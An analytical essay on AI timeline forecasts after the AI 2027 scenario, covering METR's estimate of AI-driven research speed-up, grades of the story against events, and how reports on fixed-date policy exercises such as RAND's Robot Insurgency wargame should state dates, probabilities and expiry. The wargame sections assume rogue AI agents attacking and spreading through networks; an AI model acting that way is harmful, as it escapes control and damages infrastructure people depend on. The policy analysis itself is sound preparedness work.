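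Forecasts moved sharply on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

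Their main evidence was a study by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng), in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. This gives the pace of progress due to AI:

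1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a pace of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR's 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same formula gives a pace of about 1.08, and the lead over *AI 2027* would probably disappear. The 80% in the formula is an acknowledged guess, and the public version of METR's report omits the evidence that growth in training compute can't explain the speed-up.

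Other people read the evidence differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomes the shorter timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI could reliably complete only much shorter real research tasks than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of those tasks also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so part of the disagreement may come from looking at different companies.

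The forecasts have also become conditional. Until August, the forecasters hadn't settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them assumed the dates didn't. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they decided to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It states this condition in the third paragraph, but the title, which describes the intelligence explosion as likely "in 2027 After All", leaves it out. A press office is likely to leave it out too.

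This affects the finance ministry, whose exercise assumes that AI research becomes fully automated on 1 December 2028. The organisers had recorded that date as close to Kokotajlo's median of July. Three weeks before the day of play, his forecast for nearly the same event moved to 2027. The ministry can keep its date, which it chose because officials know the current budget rules, but it has to correct the record. It doesn't need a new exercise to see what the new forecast implies, because it has already tested December 2027. In that test, the emergency fund came too late because it takes 15 months to set up.

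### Grading the story against events

Publishing a dated story makes it possible to compare the predicted pace of events with the actual pace. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the story's quantitative predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

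The pace converts a date in the story into a real one:

real date = start + (story date − start) / pace

The story's takeoff runs through 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the story's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

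The August update raised the pace to between 70% and 90%. The five-month lead announced in November isn't a continuation of these grades, because it compares only how much AI speeds up AI research, while the grades average many measures. A constant pace is also a poor assumption for a story in which progress speeds itself up.

The grade depends on choices that readers could easily miss. By one comparison, the length of programming task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the predicted speed. Another comparison used a graph that the team had published with an error in it, and gave 0.66. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that a very low grade for the speed-up of AI research came mostly from a revised estimate of the speed-up's absolute level, and much less from slow growth.

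Some of the story's other predictions have been less accurate than its predicted pace of progress. *AI 2027* imagines a leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the February grading puts the real lead at zero to two months. The story also has China merging its AI projects under state control in mid-2026, and in August AI Futures Project judged that this hadn't happened. The story got the gap between Chinese and American models about right, at roughly six months.

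So the year could turn out to be right even if other parts of the scenario are wrong, which would matter to anyone reusing the story as a game. In the hopeful ending, the leading company slows down for a few months to make its AI safer. A company with a rival one month behind has much less room to do that, so the game's designer would have to explain why the rival doesn't overtake it.

### Which findings outlive the date

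RAND's Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 or early 2026, so its assumed date has passed. Its findings about how the available choices relate to one another can still hold, but those that depend on what existed in 2025 may not.

| Finding | What it depends on | Use after the date |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must learn quickly who launched an attack | The best responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI exclude one another | Usable while those responses conflict |
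| Officials need to know whether an AI attacked by accident | A mistake and a deliberate attack call for different replies | Usable |
| The government can't shut down selected machines | Equipment, laws and contacts with manufacturers in 2025 | Check first |
| Officials need AI companies' help to analyse a rogue model | Where AI specialists worked in 2025 | Check first |
| Officials don't know which vital infrastructure to disconnect first | Government planning in 2025 | Check first |

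The advice to work with China against rogue agents is only partly reusable. Agents that spread through the world's networks would still be hard to stop without China. But whether Beijing would agree, and how quickly, depends on relations at the time, so an answer from 2025 is of little use a year or two later.

An organiser can sort most findings by asking what discovery today would make each one false. A finding needs checking if the answer is a new law, a new agency or a change in who leads. It will probably last longer if the answer is that two options no longer conflict.

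Smith and colleagues assumed the attack rather than predicting it, so the game would not be prophetic if AI agents broke into real networks, or a failure if nothing had happened by the assumed date. A real incident could still test individual findings. Investigators' records would show how long they took to identify the attacker, and whether officials held back a response until they knew who it was.

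RAND set the story 12 to 18 months from the day of play, so it can move the date forward each time. A session in December 2026 would open its story between December 2027 and June 2028. But the rest of the game's world matches the real one on the day of play, so players in 2026 start from a different world from those in 2025. Organisers should treat the new sessions as a new version and not combine their results with those of the four old runs. If a fifth group is more willing to blame an AI, for example, the cause may be the scenario or the past year's news.

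### What a report should state

Most of the misreadings of *AI 2027* would have been harder to make if a few facts had stood next to the year. A report on a fixed-date exercise should give them on its first page:

1. **The date, the event and the reason.** Name the event precisely, since the *AI 2027* team alone has forecast an automated coder, a superhuman AI researcher and expert-level AI, all with different dates. Copy the reason from the record that the organisers signed before the first run.
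2. **The authors' own probability.** Give each author's chance of arrival by the date, and state whether the date is anyone's median or most likely year. "We offer no probability" is an acceptable entry. Silence isn't, because readers supply a number themselves. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this problem with a real prediction, in which phrases like "we expect" sound like more than 50% while other statements by the company don't.
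3. **Whether players could move the date.** If they could, list the rules and keep their effects apart from the players' choices.
4. **Which conclusions the organisers tested at other dates,** and roughly where each one changes.
5. **An expiry date.** Name the day after which nobody should use the results without checking them.

The organisers should also keep the year out of the title. A title such as "An emergency fund for AGI within two years" is duller than a bare year and will reach fewer people. *AI 2027* probably owed some of its audience to its name. Using the year may be worthwhile for a forecast meant for the general public, but a ministry doesn't need the extra readers.

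The expiry date takes a little arithmetic. A recommendation stops making sense once there is no longer time to carry it out:

last useful start = assumed date − build time

For the ministry's fund, this is 1 September 2027, 15 months before 1 December 2028. Appointing the official who can approve emergency payments takes two months, so the date for that is 1 October 2028. The scenario's background needs an earlier check, because the story opens on 1 March 2027 and from that day anyone can compare the briefing with the news.

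The ministry's opening paragraph might then read as follows, with invented probabilities:

"We supposed that AI would take over all AI research and development on 1 December 2028. We chose that date because officials know today's budget rules and ministers. It is not a forecast. The organisers' estimates of the chance that this happens by then range from 15% to 70%. Players could not change the date. The emergency fund would come too late if the takeover happened in December 2027, and the money would sit idle for years if it happened in December 2035. The scenario is due for a check against events on 1 March 2027, and our advice on the fund expires after 1 September 2027."

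A journalist could still shorten this to "ministry prepares for AGI in 2028", but would have to leave out the sentence that contradicts it. The ministry could point to that sentence when asking for a correction.

### The list applied to Robot Insurgency

RAND's report on Robot Insurgency is more careful than most. Its title contains no year, and Smith and colleagues describe AGI as hypothetical and its definition as contested. The table compares the list with their description of the exercise:

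| Item | What Smith and colleagues provide | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Date and event | A story 12 to 18 months ahead, placed elsewhere in late 2025 or early 2026; uncontrolled AI agents | A single calendar date |
| Reason | AI was improving fast, so they wanted to explore a crisis in the short term | |
| Probability | A general remark that AGI is technically credible but uncertain | A probability for a crisis like this one by then, or a statement that they offer none |
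| Whether players could move it | The attack has already happened when play begins | A sentence telling readers so |
| Other dates tested | Four runs of the same scenario | Which recommendations would change with more or less time |
| Expiry | | A date for checking the findings |

The missing probability matters less here than it would in *AI 2027*, because RAND isn't forecasting, but it still matters for the advice. Smith and colleagues suggest capabilities the government might invest in, such as rapid analysis of AI models, and nobody can rank these against other spending without some view of how likely the crisis is.

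Leaving "Expiry" blank creates a more practical problem. An official who finds the report in 2027 will read that the government has little ability to shut down selected machines. The scenario's crisis was due by early 2026, and the description of the exercise doesn't indicate whether the weakness is still current. Smith and colleagues could fix this by adding one line: "Check our findings about what the government can do before relying on them after spring 2026."
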